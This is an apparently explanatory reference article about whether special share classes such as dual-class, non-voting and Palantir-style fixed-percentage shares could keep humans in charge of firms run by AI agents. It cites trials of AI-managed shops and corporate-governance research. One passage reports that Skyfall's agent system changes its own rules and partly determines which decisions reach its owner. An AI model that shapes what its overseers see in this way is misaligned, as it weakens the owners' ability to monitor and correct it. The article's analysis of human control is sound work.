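# Can Control Rights Keep Humans in Charge of AI-Run Firms?

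## What are control rights, and what is an AI-run firm?

Control rights are the legal powers to decide what a company does, such as votes at shareholder meetings, the right to appoint directors, and vetoes over particular decisions. They usually come in proportion to ownership, but company law in many countries lets companies separate the two. Founders have long used special classes of shares to keep control of companies that other people mostly own, and governments have used them to keep a veto over industries they sold. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, now do a growing part of the work at some companies and manage a few very small ones. Special share classes might therefore also be used to keep humans in charge of a firm that needs hardly any human labour. Whether this would work depends on whether humans keep the votes and whether those votes still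 determine what the firm does.

### What a share carries

An ordinary share carries two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are claims on the company's profits and on the value of its shares. The holder receives dividends when the company pays them, and part of the price if someone buys the whole business. Control rights normally take the form of one vote per share. Someone who owns 100 of a company's 1,000 shares therefore collects a tenth of every dividend and casts a tenth of the votes. If another holder has 51% of the votes and elects the whole board, that tenth of the votes may be worth nothing, even though the dividends still provide income.

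Companies can also give shareholders a share of the votes that differs from their share of the equity. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, reports that the asset manager BlackRock held 6.1% of Google's parent company Alphabet, a stake worth roughly $130 billion, but could cast only 2.5% of the votes. The gap between a holder's share of the votes and their share of the equity is called the wedge. It worked against BlackRock and in favour of Google's founders, who took the company public in 2004 with a class of stock that carried extra votes.

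### The chain of command

Shareholders use their votes to control a company indirectly. Their authority passes to the board of directors, then to the executives, and then to the people who carry out daily operations.

Shareholders elect the directors and can usually vote them out. They also vote on a few fundamental changes, such as a merger or an amendment to the charter (the company's founding document), though in the United States generally only after the board has proposed the change. They have little other power. Davis points out that most shareholder proposals in the American system are advisory. The sitting board also nominates the candidates for its own seats, and they almost always run unopposed.

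The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets executive pay, declares dividends, and approves strategy, large acquisitions and the issue of new shares. Directors do this part-time, in periodic meetings, and rely mostly on papers the executives prepare. The executives decide nearly everything else, including what to make, what to charge, whom to hire and which contracts to sign. Below them, managers and staff do the work and settle many small questions that their superiors never hear about.

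Each link in the chain controls the next mainly through the power to replace it. A shareholder with 60% of the votes cannot instruct a factory manager to change suppliers, but can elect directors, who can appoint a chief executive, who can give the instruction. The threat of replacement is often enough, but shareholders sometimes carry it out. In 2021 a tiny investment fund called Engine No. 1 argued that the oil company Exxon was adapting too slowly to climate risk. It won over three giant index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, and with their votes it put three dissident directors on Exxon's board. The shareholders still had no direct say over how Exxon ran its oil fields.

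Owners accept this indirect arrangement because they cannot write down in advance everything they would want done. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) gives the example of a manager told to buy raw materials at a set price. If the market price falls, the company overpays. A better rule, such as "buy at the lowest price", still fails when the cheapest supplier ships poor material or is about to have a labor dispute. So the owner gives the manager discretion, and the company benefits from judgments that no rule anticipated.

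### Why owners and managers conflict

When managers have discretion, they can use it at the owners' expense, and economists and lawyers have studied this problem for almost a century. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), described large American companies whose shares were spread among so many small holders that no owner could control the managers. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling developed a theory of the incentives behind the problem. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company and spends $1 million of its money on a private jet that does nothing for the business. The executive gets all the benefit of the jet but bears only $100,000 of the cost, while the other shareholders bear $900,000. The smaller the manager's stake, the less of the cost the manager bears. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs,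 and they included the money that owners spend on monitoring managers and that managers spend on showing they can be trusted. They wanted to explain why millions of people nevertheless invest their savings in companies run by near-strangers.

Part of the answer, as Davis retells it, is a set of institutions around the chain of command. Boards pay executives in stock so that they care about its price. Directors have reputations to protect, outside accountants audit the books, and analysts study the results. If all of this fails, an investor can buy a majority of the shares, elect new directors and replace the management. Davis argues that the whole arrangement depends on the possibility of such a takeover, because good incentives don't make an inept chief executive competent. Many of these safeguards assume a human manager who wants money, fears disgrace and would rather keep the job, and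 an AI system in the same post may not respond to any of them in the same way.

### Degrees of AI-run firm

An AI-run firm is a company in which AI systems do most of the work and make most operating decisions, regardless of who owns it. Companies become AI-run gradually, and a company's software department may be much further along than its legal department.

In the mildest case, AI does tasks and people manage. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, works this way in much of its engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers set the goals, direct the work and review it. Such a company has a largely artificial engineering workforce, but people still make the operating decisions, so it does not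 meet the definition of an AI-run firm.

A further step is for AI to manage while a human signs off on some of its decisions. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, sells Steve, a network of AI agents that runs small online businesses this way. According to the company's November 2026 press release, software called the policy engine checks each action before it runs against an ordered list of rules, based on the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. The engine then lets the action run, lets it run and notifies the owner, holds it for the owner's approval, or blocks it. For instance, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 automatically and ask to see anything larger.

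How much control a right of approval gives depends on the limit the owner sets. An owner who sets the refund limit at $30 and one who sets it at $30,000 both have this right, but only the first will use it often. The list in the same document contains both rules the owner wrote and rules the system has learned over time. Skyfall says that the owner's goals and permissions bind every change the system makes to itself, but the software still partly determines which decisions reach the owner.

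In the most advanced case, an AI system manages the firm and humans sit only on the board. The humans choose the firm's aims, read the reports and can replace the AI system, much as directors can now replace a chief executive. As of December 2026, no large company is known to operate this way.

A business could go further and have no humans in it at all. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and collects payment through smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. If the record of its owner disappeared, the newsletter would keep running, and control rights would not help because nobody would hold them. Fagan also expects that under full automation a corporate manager would come to resemble a trustee, who protects property and has few business judgments left to make. That seems right for the newsletter,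 where instructions can cover nearly every case. It fits less well where an AI agent has to choose stock, negotiate with suppliers and hire people. Such an agent exercises the discretion that owners used to give to managers, so owners may have the same conflicts with it that they had with managers.

### How far firms had gone by late 2026

The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, an AI safety startup. It installed an AI-operated vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office around mid-2025 and within a year had moved on to shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

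The company signed a three-year lease for a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. *On Running a Real Business*, a page on the shop's website written in the agent's voice, listed consignment deals, a book club and growing revenue after 13 days. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop had made sales but no profit by August 2026.

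The dismissal in Stan's headline shows how much human management remained. One worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and kept issuing warnings and arranging extra training. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs stepped in, told the agent to search its memory for its own rules, and asked whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs, not the agent, is the legal employer of everyone in the shop.

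A sister experiment in Stockholm went worse. A café run by an agent built on Google's Gemini model opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. About a month later it had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), which drew on Associated Press reporting. The agent had arranged the electricity, the permits for outdoor seating and the accounts with wholesalers. It had also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. A member of Andon's staff attributed these orders to the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, explaining that the agent had no record of an old order once it dropped out of the window.

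Skyfall's results are more encouraging but harder to judge, because the company supplied them. It runs three small digital businesses it bought. Monthly revenue at one rose by 127.7%. Skyfall's release says revenue at another "stabilized" after five years of decline, though Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, adds that it was still about 3% below its level at the time of purchase. The third had been on the system for only a week. Stanciuc also describes a website update that stalled because two agents kept handing the same task back to each other, until the system changed its own rules and gave a coordinating agent the power to settle such disputes. A human manager might have made the same change to the firm's internal organisation, but here software made it.

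These are all tiny businesses, each with an owner close by who can watch it in detail. The AI developers are far larger, but the evidence from them is more about AI doing work than managing it. In one project that Anthropic reported, Claude-based agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best achievable performance. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, while humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

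Outsiders have trouble checking how far this has gone. METR, an independent evaluator, received extensive access to study how much AI is speeding up research and development at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up competitors. Much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to interpret it.

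### A test of meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common in debates about autonomous weapons. For companies it needs a definition of its own, and the one that follows is this reference's working definition, not an established legal standard. Humans have meaningful control of a firm when they can do four things:

1. learn what the firm does;
2. decide otherwise;
3. have that decision carried out;
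4. keep the power to do all of this over time.

For example, the chief executive of a listed furniture maker that uses no AI might want to close a plant. The directors learn of the plan from papers written by the executive's own staff, which is a weakness, but they can also question the auditors, visit the plant, or hear from a finance director who thinks the figures are wrong. They can decide otherwise because the law gives them the vote and because enough people understand furniture-making to tell them the alternatives. If the chief executive ignores their decision, they can appoint a successor whom the staff will probably obey, perhaps with some grumbling and delay. The directors keep this power as long as the shareholders who elected them keep their votes, and nothing about making furniture weakens those votes over time.

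The ordinary company therefore meets the conditions, though imperfectly. Its weak point is information. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, the effective influence held by whoever knows what is going on. Special shares apply most directly to the fourth condition and supply the legal part of the second. They do much less for the first and third, which in the furniture company depend on human employees who notice things, talk, and follow or refuse orders. The gradual disempowerment argument starts from the worry that institutions will stop depending on people in this way.

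The furniture maker also has a human fallback, because when its shareholders and directors grow inattentive, control passes to its executives. They may serve themselves at the owners' expense, but they are still people, subject to the law and open to persuasion. Berle and Means described a transfer of power from one group of people to another. In a firm managed by AI, the same inattention would leave no person making the operating decisions.

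## How do special share classes let a minority keep control?

Founders who hold ordinary shares lose voting power when they sell some of them. They also lose it through dilution, when the company issues new shares to raise money or pay staff and the founders' percentage falls. Special share classes slow both losses, and the strongest design almost stops them. Companies combine four devices: shares with extra votes, shares with no votes, board seats that only one class can fill, and a fixed-percentage share, which carries a set part of the vote however many other shares the company issues.

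### High-vote shares

A company with dual-class shares has two or more classes of common stock with different votes per share. Typically the public buys shares with one vote and insiders keep shares with ten, while both classes pay the same dividend per share. Palantir, a data-analysis company, has two such classes. Under Palantir's *Description of Capital Stock*, a ten-vote share becomes a one-vote share when its holder transfers it. Holders can move shares into their own trusts and companies without losing the extra votes, and the board can approve other exceptions.

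Conversion keeps an outsider from gaining control by buying a founder's shares, because the shares lose their extra votes when sold. It also gives insiders who don't sell a larger share of the vote. Suppose a company has 100 shares. Two founders hold ten each, with ten votes a share, and the public holds the other 80, with one vote a share. Each founder has 100 of the 280 votes, or 36%. If one founder sells everything, those ten shares carry ten votes instead of 100. The remaining founder then has 100 of 190 votes, a 53% majority, without buying any shares.

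### The control threshold

How little equity can insiders own and still outvote everyone else? Suppose they hold a fraction *a* of the equity, all in shares with *k* votes, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. The insiders then cast *ka* votes for every 1 − *a* votes on the other side. They have a majority when *ka* > 1 − *a*, which rearranges to

*a* > 1/(*k* + 1).

With one vote per share, the threshold is 50%. With ten votes per share, it is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Renaissance Capital, a firm that tracks new listings, reported a ratio of 15 to 1 at the crypto company BitGo, which lowers the threshold to about 6.3%, and 30 to 1 at the software seller Navan, which lowers it to about 3.2%.

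Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, examined the governance documents of American dual-class companies and found that over 80% allowed the controller to hold less than 10% of the equity and still be assured of control. A ten-to-one voting ratio between share classes is enough by itself to allow this.

The formula assumes that insiders own all the high-vote shares, so it gives the lowest possible threshold for each ratio. If other people own some of these shares, their votes count against the insiders. At ten votes per share, each 1% of the company's equity that others hold as high-vote shares raises the threshold by about 0.8 percentage points. This probably explains why Mark Zuckerberg needed at least 12.8% of Facebook's equity in 2016, by Bebchuk and Kastiel's calculation, rather than 9.1%.

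A controller may not need a majority of the votes, because many small shareholders never vote. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put effective control at around 30% of the votes. A holder of ten-vote shares can reach that level with about 4.1% of the equity if all other shares carry one vote.

### How founders lose the majority

In the same company of 100 shares, the founders together own 20% of the equity but have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%.

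Suppose first that the company keeps issuing one-vote shares while the founders neither buy nor sell. The founders lose their majority when the public's votes match their 200, which takes 120 new shares on top of the original 100. The founders then own 20 of 220 shares, or 9.1%, which is the threshold. A company reaches this point in a little over eight years if its share count grows by 10% a year, and in about 27 years if it grows by 3%.

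Now suppose the company issues no new shares and the founders sell some of theirs. Each share they sell converts to a one-vote share, so the founders lose ten votes and the other shareholders gain one. After *x* sales the founders have 10(20 − *x*) votes against 80 + *x*, and the two sides are equal when *x* is about 10.9. The founders can therefore sell about 55% of their holding before they lose their majority, at which point they again hold 9.1% of the equity.

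Founders lose their majority sooner if they sell shares and the company also issues new ones. Founders who sell six of their 20 shares at the start have 140 votes against everyone else's 86. The company then needs to issue only 54 new shares to end their majority. If the total number of shares grows 10% a year, that takes about four and a half years, compared with eight if the founders sell none.

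### Non-voting shares

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, expected dilution to weaken their control. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published in April 2012, they wrote that routine share awards to employees, and possibly acquisitions paid for in stock, would "likely undermine this dual-class structure". To preserve their control, they proposed a new class of non-voting shares, which Google would distribute to every existing shareholder. Google could then pay staff and buy companies with shares that carried no votes. Bloxham (2012), in *Et tu, Google?*, pointed out that the founders still held a majority of the votes, so they could pass the plan without other shareholders' consent.

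Non-voting shares also let founders sell equity without giving up votes. Suppose the company in the example gives every holder two non-voting shares for each share they own. There are now 300 shares, and the founders have their original 20 plus 40 without votes. They can sell all 40, which takes their equity from 20% to 6.7%, and still cast 71% of the votes. If they then sell high-vote shares too, they keep a majority until their equity falls to about 3%, a third of the old threshold.

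Facebook proposed issuing non-voting shares in 2016, and Zuckerberg's own votes approved the plan. It would have cut the stake he needed to keep control from 12.8% to about 4.3%, but the company dropped it in September 2017 when facing a shareholder lawsuit. By then Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had already gone public with non-voting shares. Its two founders owned about 18% each after the listing. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the founders could cut their stakes to 1.4% each and keep control. They did not find this figure in Snap's offering documents.

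### Board seats for one class

A charter can also let one class elect a set number of directors. The family that controls the New York Times has long relied on a class of stock that elects about 70% of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a newer case, in which a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors with a single share.

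Dilution doesn't affect a class's right to elect a set number of directors. A class that fills six of ten seats does so whether it makes up 20% of the equity or 0.2%. This right gives less control than a majority of all votes would, because other shareholders can still vote down a merger or a charter amendment. But such changes generally start with the board, so whoever elects most of the directors can usually prevent a vote on them. A related device protects one person from removal. At SpaceX, as Davis explains, only the holders of the high-vote class can remove Elon Musk, who owns most of it.

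### The fixed-percentage share

Palantir's third share class, Class F, is the model for the fixed-percentage share. A trust holds 1,005,000 Class F shares for the three founders, Alexander Karp, Stephen Cohen and Peter Thiel. For each shareholder vote, the company counts the votes from the founders' other shares, then gives Class F enough votes to bring the founders to 49.999999% of the total.

If everyone else has *O* votes and the founders have *G* from their other shares, Class F needs almost exactly *O* − *G* votes to give the founders about half the total. Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the figures for the election of directors that June. Other shareholders had 2,282,041,040 votes, and the founders had 1,016,238,156 from their other shares. Class F therefore received 1,265,802,792 votes, or about 1,260 per share. That left the founders 92 votes short of the other shareholders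 combined, although they and their affiliates owned only about 7.1% of the shares.

The table below adds a share of this kind to the 100-share example and ignores the small amount of equity it carries.

| Event | Founders' equity | Founders' votes with ten-vote shares only | Founders' votes with a fixed-percentage share added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 71% | 71% |
| Company issues 120 new one-vote shares | 9.1% | 50% | 50% |
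| Company issues 300 new one-vote shares | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Company issues none, founders sell 15 of their 20 shares | 5% | 34% | 50% |

At the start the founders already have more than half the votes, so the special share carries none. After 300 new shares are issued, the public has 380 votes and the founders have 200, so the special share adds the 180 they need to match it. After the large sale it adds 45. Neither event can push the founders below half by more than a tiny fraction of a vote. In a simpler version, which Lichtenberg reports at Anthropic, the founders' single special share always carries 50.1% of the votes.

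Palantir's founders have just under half of the votes, which is enough for most purposes. In board elections, the candidates with the most votes win, and the company calculates the founders' percentage from all the shares that could vote, not just those that do. If holders of a fifth of the other votes stay away, the founders cast about 56% of the votes. To beat them, practically every other shareholder would have to vote for the same rival candidates. On most other questions, the company calculates the percentage from only the shares present, so the founders need very little outside support.

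The founders' control has some limits. A merger that changes control of the company needs 55% of all votes, so the founders need support from holders of about a tenth of the votes they don't control. Large deals between a founder and the company need either two-thirds of the votes or the approval of an independent committee. The trustee votes the Class F shares as at least two of the three founders instruct, and if no two agree, it withholds its vote or abstains. Thiel votes a separate block, about 1.9% of the total, as he chooses.

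### What can still end it

Palantir's Class F shares lose their special voting power if the founders together own fewer than 100 million shares and similar securities. The founders held about 502 million in August 2020, so they could sell four-fifths of that and keep the power. In April 2026, 100 million was about 4% of Palantir's shares. Because the charter sets a number and not a percentage, that percentage falls whenever the company issues new shares. Dilution therefore makes Class F control easier to keep, although it weakens an ordinary high-vote holding.

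The number of shares the founders must hold also falls when one of them leaves the arrangement. Palantir estimates that Karp's exit would lower it by about 57 million and Thiel's by about 31 million. If both left, Cohen would need only around 12 million shares, half a percent of the company, to direct nearly half of its votes.

The founders can give up the arrangement. Otherwise, it lasts until each of them has died or been found by a court to be permanently and totally disabled. The Class F shares, which nobody can inherit or buy, then convert to ordinary ten-vote stock. Some charters have a sunset clause, which ends special voting rights on a set date or after a certain event, but this one sets no end date. A fixed-percentage share can therefore protect control against new share issues and sales, but that control still depends on the lifetimes of three named people. Founders who wanted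 human control to outlast them would have to give the share to a body that can replace its own members.

A court could also strike the shares down. In March 2021, a Palantir shareholder asked the Delaware Court of Chancery, the main American court for company disputes, to invalidate them, arguing that state law did not allow a share with a floating number of votes. The court's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Class Action* records that the two sides argued the question in October 2021 and then agreed to settle. Palantir promised to propose changes to its charter and bylaws, and the shareholders received no money. The case settled before the court ruled on whether such shares are valid, and Class F was still in place in April 2026. The founders had a strong point in their favour because holders of most of the outside votes in every class had consented to the structure in 2020,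 before the listing. Google's founders had not needed outside consent for their non-voting shares.

### How common special shares have become

In 2025, 90 companies first sold shares to the public through American initial public offerings (IPOs), and 37 of them (41%) were dual-class, according to Jay Ritter's *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). Among technology companies, 15 of 31 (48%) were dual-class. The average for all IPOs since 1980 is about 10%, and in 1980 only one of 71 companies was dual-class.

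Ritter's figures stop at the end of 2025, and that year's jump from 22% in 2024 may not last. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, used a narrower sample that leaves out some unusual corporate structures, and put the 2025 share at about 35%, up from roughly 10% in 2000. Both counts show a large rise, which Adams and Ferreira attribute mainly to venture-backed technology companies still run by their founders. The trend also depends on market conditions. Renaissance Capital notes that special shares are easier to sell to investors in a boom, and Ritter's figure fell from 33% in the busy year of 2021 to 21% in 2022.

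Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026) estimate in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* that dual-class companies' share of American stock market value grew from just over 2% in the early 1980s to over 9% between 2013 and 2022.

### What founders and critics argue

Founders mostly say they need time and independence. Google's founders said that freedom from outside pressure let them make long-term bets such as Chrome and YouTube. Musk has made a similar demand at Tesla, which has only one class of shares. In a remark that Adams and Ferreira quote, he was uneasy about "building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the advice of firms that tell investors how to vote.

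Kim and colleagues make this argument more precise. A founder puts years of effort into one company, and much of that effort would be worth little anywhere else. Once the work is done, ordinary shareholders can vote the founder out and keep the results. A founder who expects this will put in less effort. Votes that nobody can take away solve the problem, but they also protect a founder who later runs the company for personal benefit. In their data, companies that switched from one share class to two later produced more patents than comparable companies that did not, though patents are only a rough measure of a founder's effort. The companies' market value also rose, but the gain did not last.

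Critics reply that special shares remove two safeguards at once. In a company with scattered shareholders, someone can replace a bad chief executive. Nobody can replace a majority owner, but that owner bears most of the loss from any mistake. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that a controller with a very small stake faces neither safeguard. If Snap's founders sold down to the 2.8% they jointly need to keep control, a wasted $1 million would cost them $28,000. The same incentives apply to larger decisions, such as refusing a good takeover offer or staying on as chief executive too long. Davis puts the point about replacement more bluntly, calling Musk the "dictator-for-life of SpaceX".

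Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that such protection keeps chief executives in office longer. They also describe theoretical work in which separating votes from equity makes a change of control easier, because a buyer needs fewer shares to take over. This works only if the buyer can acquire the votes, so the argument seems weak for the many companies whose high-vote shares convert to low-vote shares when sold, and weaker still for Palantir's Class F, which nobody can buy.

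Data on shareholder returns do not settle whether special share classes help or hurt investors. In Ritter's data, dual-class technology companies beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points on average over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by about two. But founders of promising companies can demand better terms, so special shares may reflect a company's strength rather than cause its success. Outside technology, dual-class and single-class companies lagged by similar amounts. Adams and Ferreira, who first surveyed the research on company value in 2008, still consider it inconclusive.

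Some investors object to what a company does, not only to what it earns. The New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* pressed the company in February 2026 about its work for federal enforcement agencies. The Comptroller argued that Palantir's independent directors have a particular responsibility for oversight because insiders hold disproportionate voting power. The founders cast nearly half of the possible votes when those directors stand for election each year.

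## Does founder control fade as a company ages?

Founders with special shares usually keep their votes longer than their equity. A founder who has sold half of their shares may still win every vote. Founders lose control only when they lose those votes, for instance when they sell all their shares or the company merges its share classes into one with equal votes, which is called a unification. In the United States, founders' stakes commonly shrink, but voluntary unifications are fairly rare.

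### Selling shares and keeping votes

The equity stake of Google's founders fell by almost half in nine years, but their share of the vote did not fall. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) traces the holdings of Larry Page and Sergey Brin through the company's filings. In 2005 the two had 26.3% of the equity and 55.6% of the votes. By March 2014 they had sold more than a third of their ten-vote shares, and Google had issued about 59 million new one-vote shares. This left them with 13.9% of the equity, but they still had 55.7% of the votes. Google's non-voting shares cannot explain this, because the company did not distribute them until April 2014.

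This happened because other early investors were also selling. They converted almost 33 million ten-vote shares into one-vote shares, which gave each remaining ten-vote share a larger share of the total vote. Cremers and colleagues calculated that the founders' votes would have fallen to 43.5% if only the founders had sold, and risen to 71.8% if only the other early investors had. By 2018 the founders' equity had fallen to 11.3% and their votes to 51.1%, still a majority.

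Google is an extreme case, but the average company moved in the same direction. Cremers and colleagues had ownership data on the directors and officers of 497 dual-class companies that listed from 1995 on. At the end of the listing year, these insiders held 43.8% of the equity on average, and the wedge between their share of the votes and their share of the equity was 14.7 percentage points. By the eighth year-end they held 34.4% of the equity, and the wedge had grown to 22.7 points. Their share of the votes, which is the sum of the two, fell only slightly, from 58.6% to 57.1%.

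That comparison overstates how well insiders kept control, because only 199 of the 497 companies were still in the sample with two share classes by the eighth year-end. A fairer comparison uses the 251 companies that kept both classes for at least five years. Their insiders' equity fell from 47.5% to 34.1% over that time, and their votes fell from 65.3% to 54.4%, so the wedge widened by only 2.5 points. Founders who also managed the company kept more of their votes. In 113 such companies, the founders' equity fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, but their votes fell only from 51.7% to 47.0%, which is usually still enough for control.

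Founders with special votes also tend to stay at the company. Of the dual-class companies run by a founder at listing, 88% still had that founder as an officer or director eight years later, or when the company left the sample, compared with 76% of similar companies with one share class.

### What ends control

In *The Dual Class Stock Structure in the United States*, Howell identified 1,103 American companies that had two share classes at some point between 1988 and 2007. Of these, 253 (23%) gave up the structure and carried on as companies.

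| How the second share class ended | Companies |
|---|---|
| Shareholders voted to merge the classes | 59 |
| A charter clause converted the shares automatically | 51 |
| Holders of low-vote shares converted them into high-vote shares | 48 |
| Merger or reorganisation | 40 |
| Holders of high-vote shares converted them into low-vote shares | 36 |
| Bankruptcy or litigation | 19 |

Howell counts the shareholder votes and the conversions by high-vote holders as voluntary. Together they account for 95 companies, about 9% of those on the list. Other conversions were automatic. Zebra Technologies' high-vote shares, for example, became ordinary ones in July 2003, when they fell below 10% of all its shares.

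Cremers and colleagues found that of 695 companies that listed with two share classes between 1980 and 2019, 124 (18%) chose to unify them within nine years. Unifications were most frequent four to six years after listing and then became rarer, so a company that had kept its special shares for ten years was less likely to give them up than one that had kept them for five.

The reason may be that a controlling shareholder gains less from unification as their stake shrinks. Suppose a founder has 10% of the equity and most of the votes in a company worth $10 billion, and unification would raise its value by 4%. Shareholders would gain $400 million in total, but the founder would get only $40 million and lose control. A founder with 30% of the equity would get $120 million. Selling shares therefore weakens a founder's reasons to give up the votes, and a wide wedge between votes and equity tends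 to last.

Control can also grow with age. In data from 1971 to 2022, Kim and colleagues counted about 350 companies that unified their shares into one class and about 230 that began with one class and later added a second. Howell describes how General Cinema added one in the mid-1980s, when hostile takeovers were frequent. The company offered to swap any ordinary share for one with ten votes, but the new shares paid lower dividends and did not trade on the market. Outside investors therefore had good reason to keep their ordinary shares, while the president's family, which owned about 29% of the company, could swap theirs for the extra votes. By the early 1990s the New York Stock Exchange and the operator of Nasdaq had barred listed companies from cutting existing shareholders' votes in this way, so American founders now have to settle most of their voting rights before they list.

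### Holders who give up control are often leaving

Howell followed everyone who had held at least 10% of the votes in the 95 companies that chose to unify their share classes. In the year before the change, these holders had 51.4% of the votes on average, up slightly from two years earlier. At the end of the unification year they had 26.0%. Merging the classes would have cut their votes to 33%, the same as their share of the equity, so they must have lost the other seven points through sales or dilution in the same year.

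The large holders kept losing votes after unification, by about 12 percentage points over the next three years. Howell attributed about two-thirds of this later fall to the holders reducing their own holdings, and only a third to the company issuing new shares. That breakdown does not cover the larger drop in the unification year. Within three years, 39 of the 95 companies had merged or their large holders had sold out completely. The large holders had gained at least 2.5 percentage points of the vote in only five companies.

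Most companies that gave reasons for unifying said they wanted to make their shares easier to trade, and Howell concludes that the large holders gave up votes so that they could sell. But in 90 of the 95 companies, those holders could already sell high-vote shares on the market or convert them and sell the converted shares. Howell suggests that a unification may signal to potential buyers that control is available, though the study does not settle why holders didn't convert a few shares at a time instead.

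When founders leave in this way, humans still hold the votes, but the new holders may be too scattered to use them. In an AI-run firm, that could leave nobody both willing and able to overrule the AI system.

### Europe and Israel

German controlling shareholders gave up control more gradually. *Timing and Wealth Effects of German Dual Class Stock Unifications* (Dittmann and Ulbricht, 2004) covers 89 German companies with two share classes, 32 of which merged them into one between 1990 and 2001. The largest shareholder held an average of 62% of the votes four years before unification, 46% just before it and 41% two years after. Most of the decline came before unification, whereas large holders in the American companies kept their votes until unification and then lost them quickly.

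Dittmann and Ulbricht conclude that having two share classes is a phase in a company's life. A family firm that needs more money than the family can supply sells non-voting shares. As the firm grows and needs more money, the low price investors pay for these shares becomes a cost to the family too, and at some point the family gives up its special votes. The statistical results fit this account. Companies that paid no dividend, which the study treats as a sign of tight finances, were more likely to merge their two share classes into one, while companies whose largest shareholder had an especially big block of votes were less likely to.

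This decline spread across much of Europe. Lauterbach and Pajuste's *The Long-Term Valuation Effects of Voluntary Dual Class Share Unifications* covers Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where the proportion of listed companies with two share classes fell from 43% in 1996 to 16% at the end of 2012. In 121 companies that chose to merge their two classes into one, the largest shareholder's votes fell from 46.9% to 36.9% on average. The loss lasted in companies with seven years of data, where the largest shareholders ended up losing 13 percentage points of the vote relative to their counterparts in companies that kept two classes.

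Special shares declined much further in these countries than in the United States. Lauterbach and Pajuste point to companies' need for new capital, bad publicity about unequal votes, and German stock indices that favoured companies with one large class of traded shares. About 41% of the European companies in an earlier study issued new equity after unifying their share classes. A company that can pay for its own growth would be under less pressure to unify, so its founders could probably keep their votes for longer.

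Israeli law stopped companies with two share classes from raising money by selling low-vote shares, and by early 2009 only seven such companies remained on the Tel Aviv exchange. Controlling shareholders, however, kept nearly all their power. In 80 unifications of share classes that Beni Lauterbach and Yishay Yafeh studied, their share of the votes fell from 69.3% to 65.7% in the year of the change and stood at 64.0% three years later, according to Howell's summary. Lauterbach and Pajuste describe the same research a little differently, saying that controlling shareholders bought votes before the change and gradually won back part of what they had lost. In both accounts, the lasting loss was small. The law removed the gap between controlling shareholders' votes and their equity, but they kept control because they owned enough equity to win with ordinary votes.

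### What investors pay for founder control

If special votes do more harm as a company gets older, investors should pay less for its shares. Researchers usually test this with Tobin's Q, a company's market value divided by roughly the value of its assets in its accounts. A Q of 2 means investors value the company at twice the recorded value of its assets.

Cremers and colleagues paired 563 dual-class companies with single-class companies in the same industry that had listed within two years of them, were of broadly similar size, and were the closest available match on profitability. At the end of the listing year, the dual-class companies had an average Q of 3.20, against 2.81 for their partners, a premium of about 14%. By the fifth year-end, both groups averaged 2.10. By the seventh, the dual-class companies averaged 1.76, against 2.06 for their partners. After the researchers adjusted for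 other differences between the companies, a small premium lasted through the sixth year. In two of three further checks, a discount appeared only from the ninth year, so the timing of the change is uncertain.

The early premium came mostly from companies run by young founders. During their first six years, dual-class companies whose founder was 49 or younger at the listing had a Q about 0.57 higher than single-class companies without a founder in charge. Single-class companies run by founders had no such premium, and neither did dual-class companies run by older founders. Q also fell most steeply later at the dual-class companies with young founders.

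Cremers and colleagues suggest that the growing wedge partly caused the decline. By years seven and eight, companies whose wedge had widened since listing had lost about 0.5 of Q relative to single-class companies. Companies whose wedge had not widened had lost about 0.2, which could have been due to chance. The estimates are imprecise enough that their margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that the wedge caused the decline.

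### Effort against private benefits

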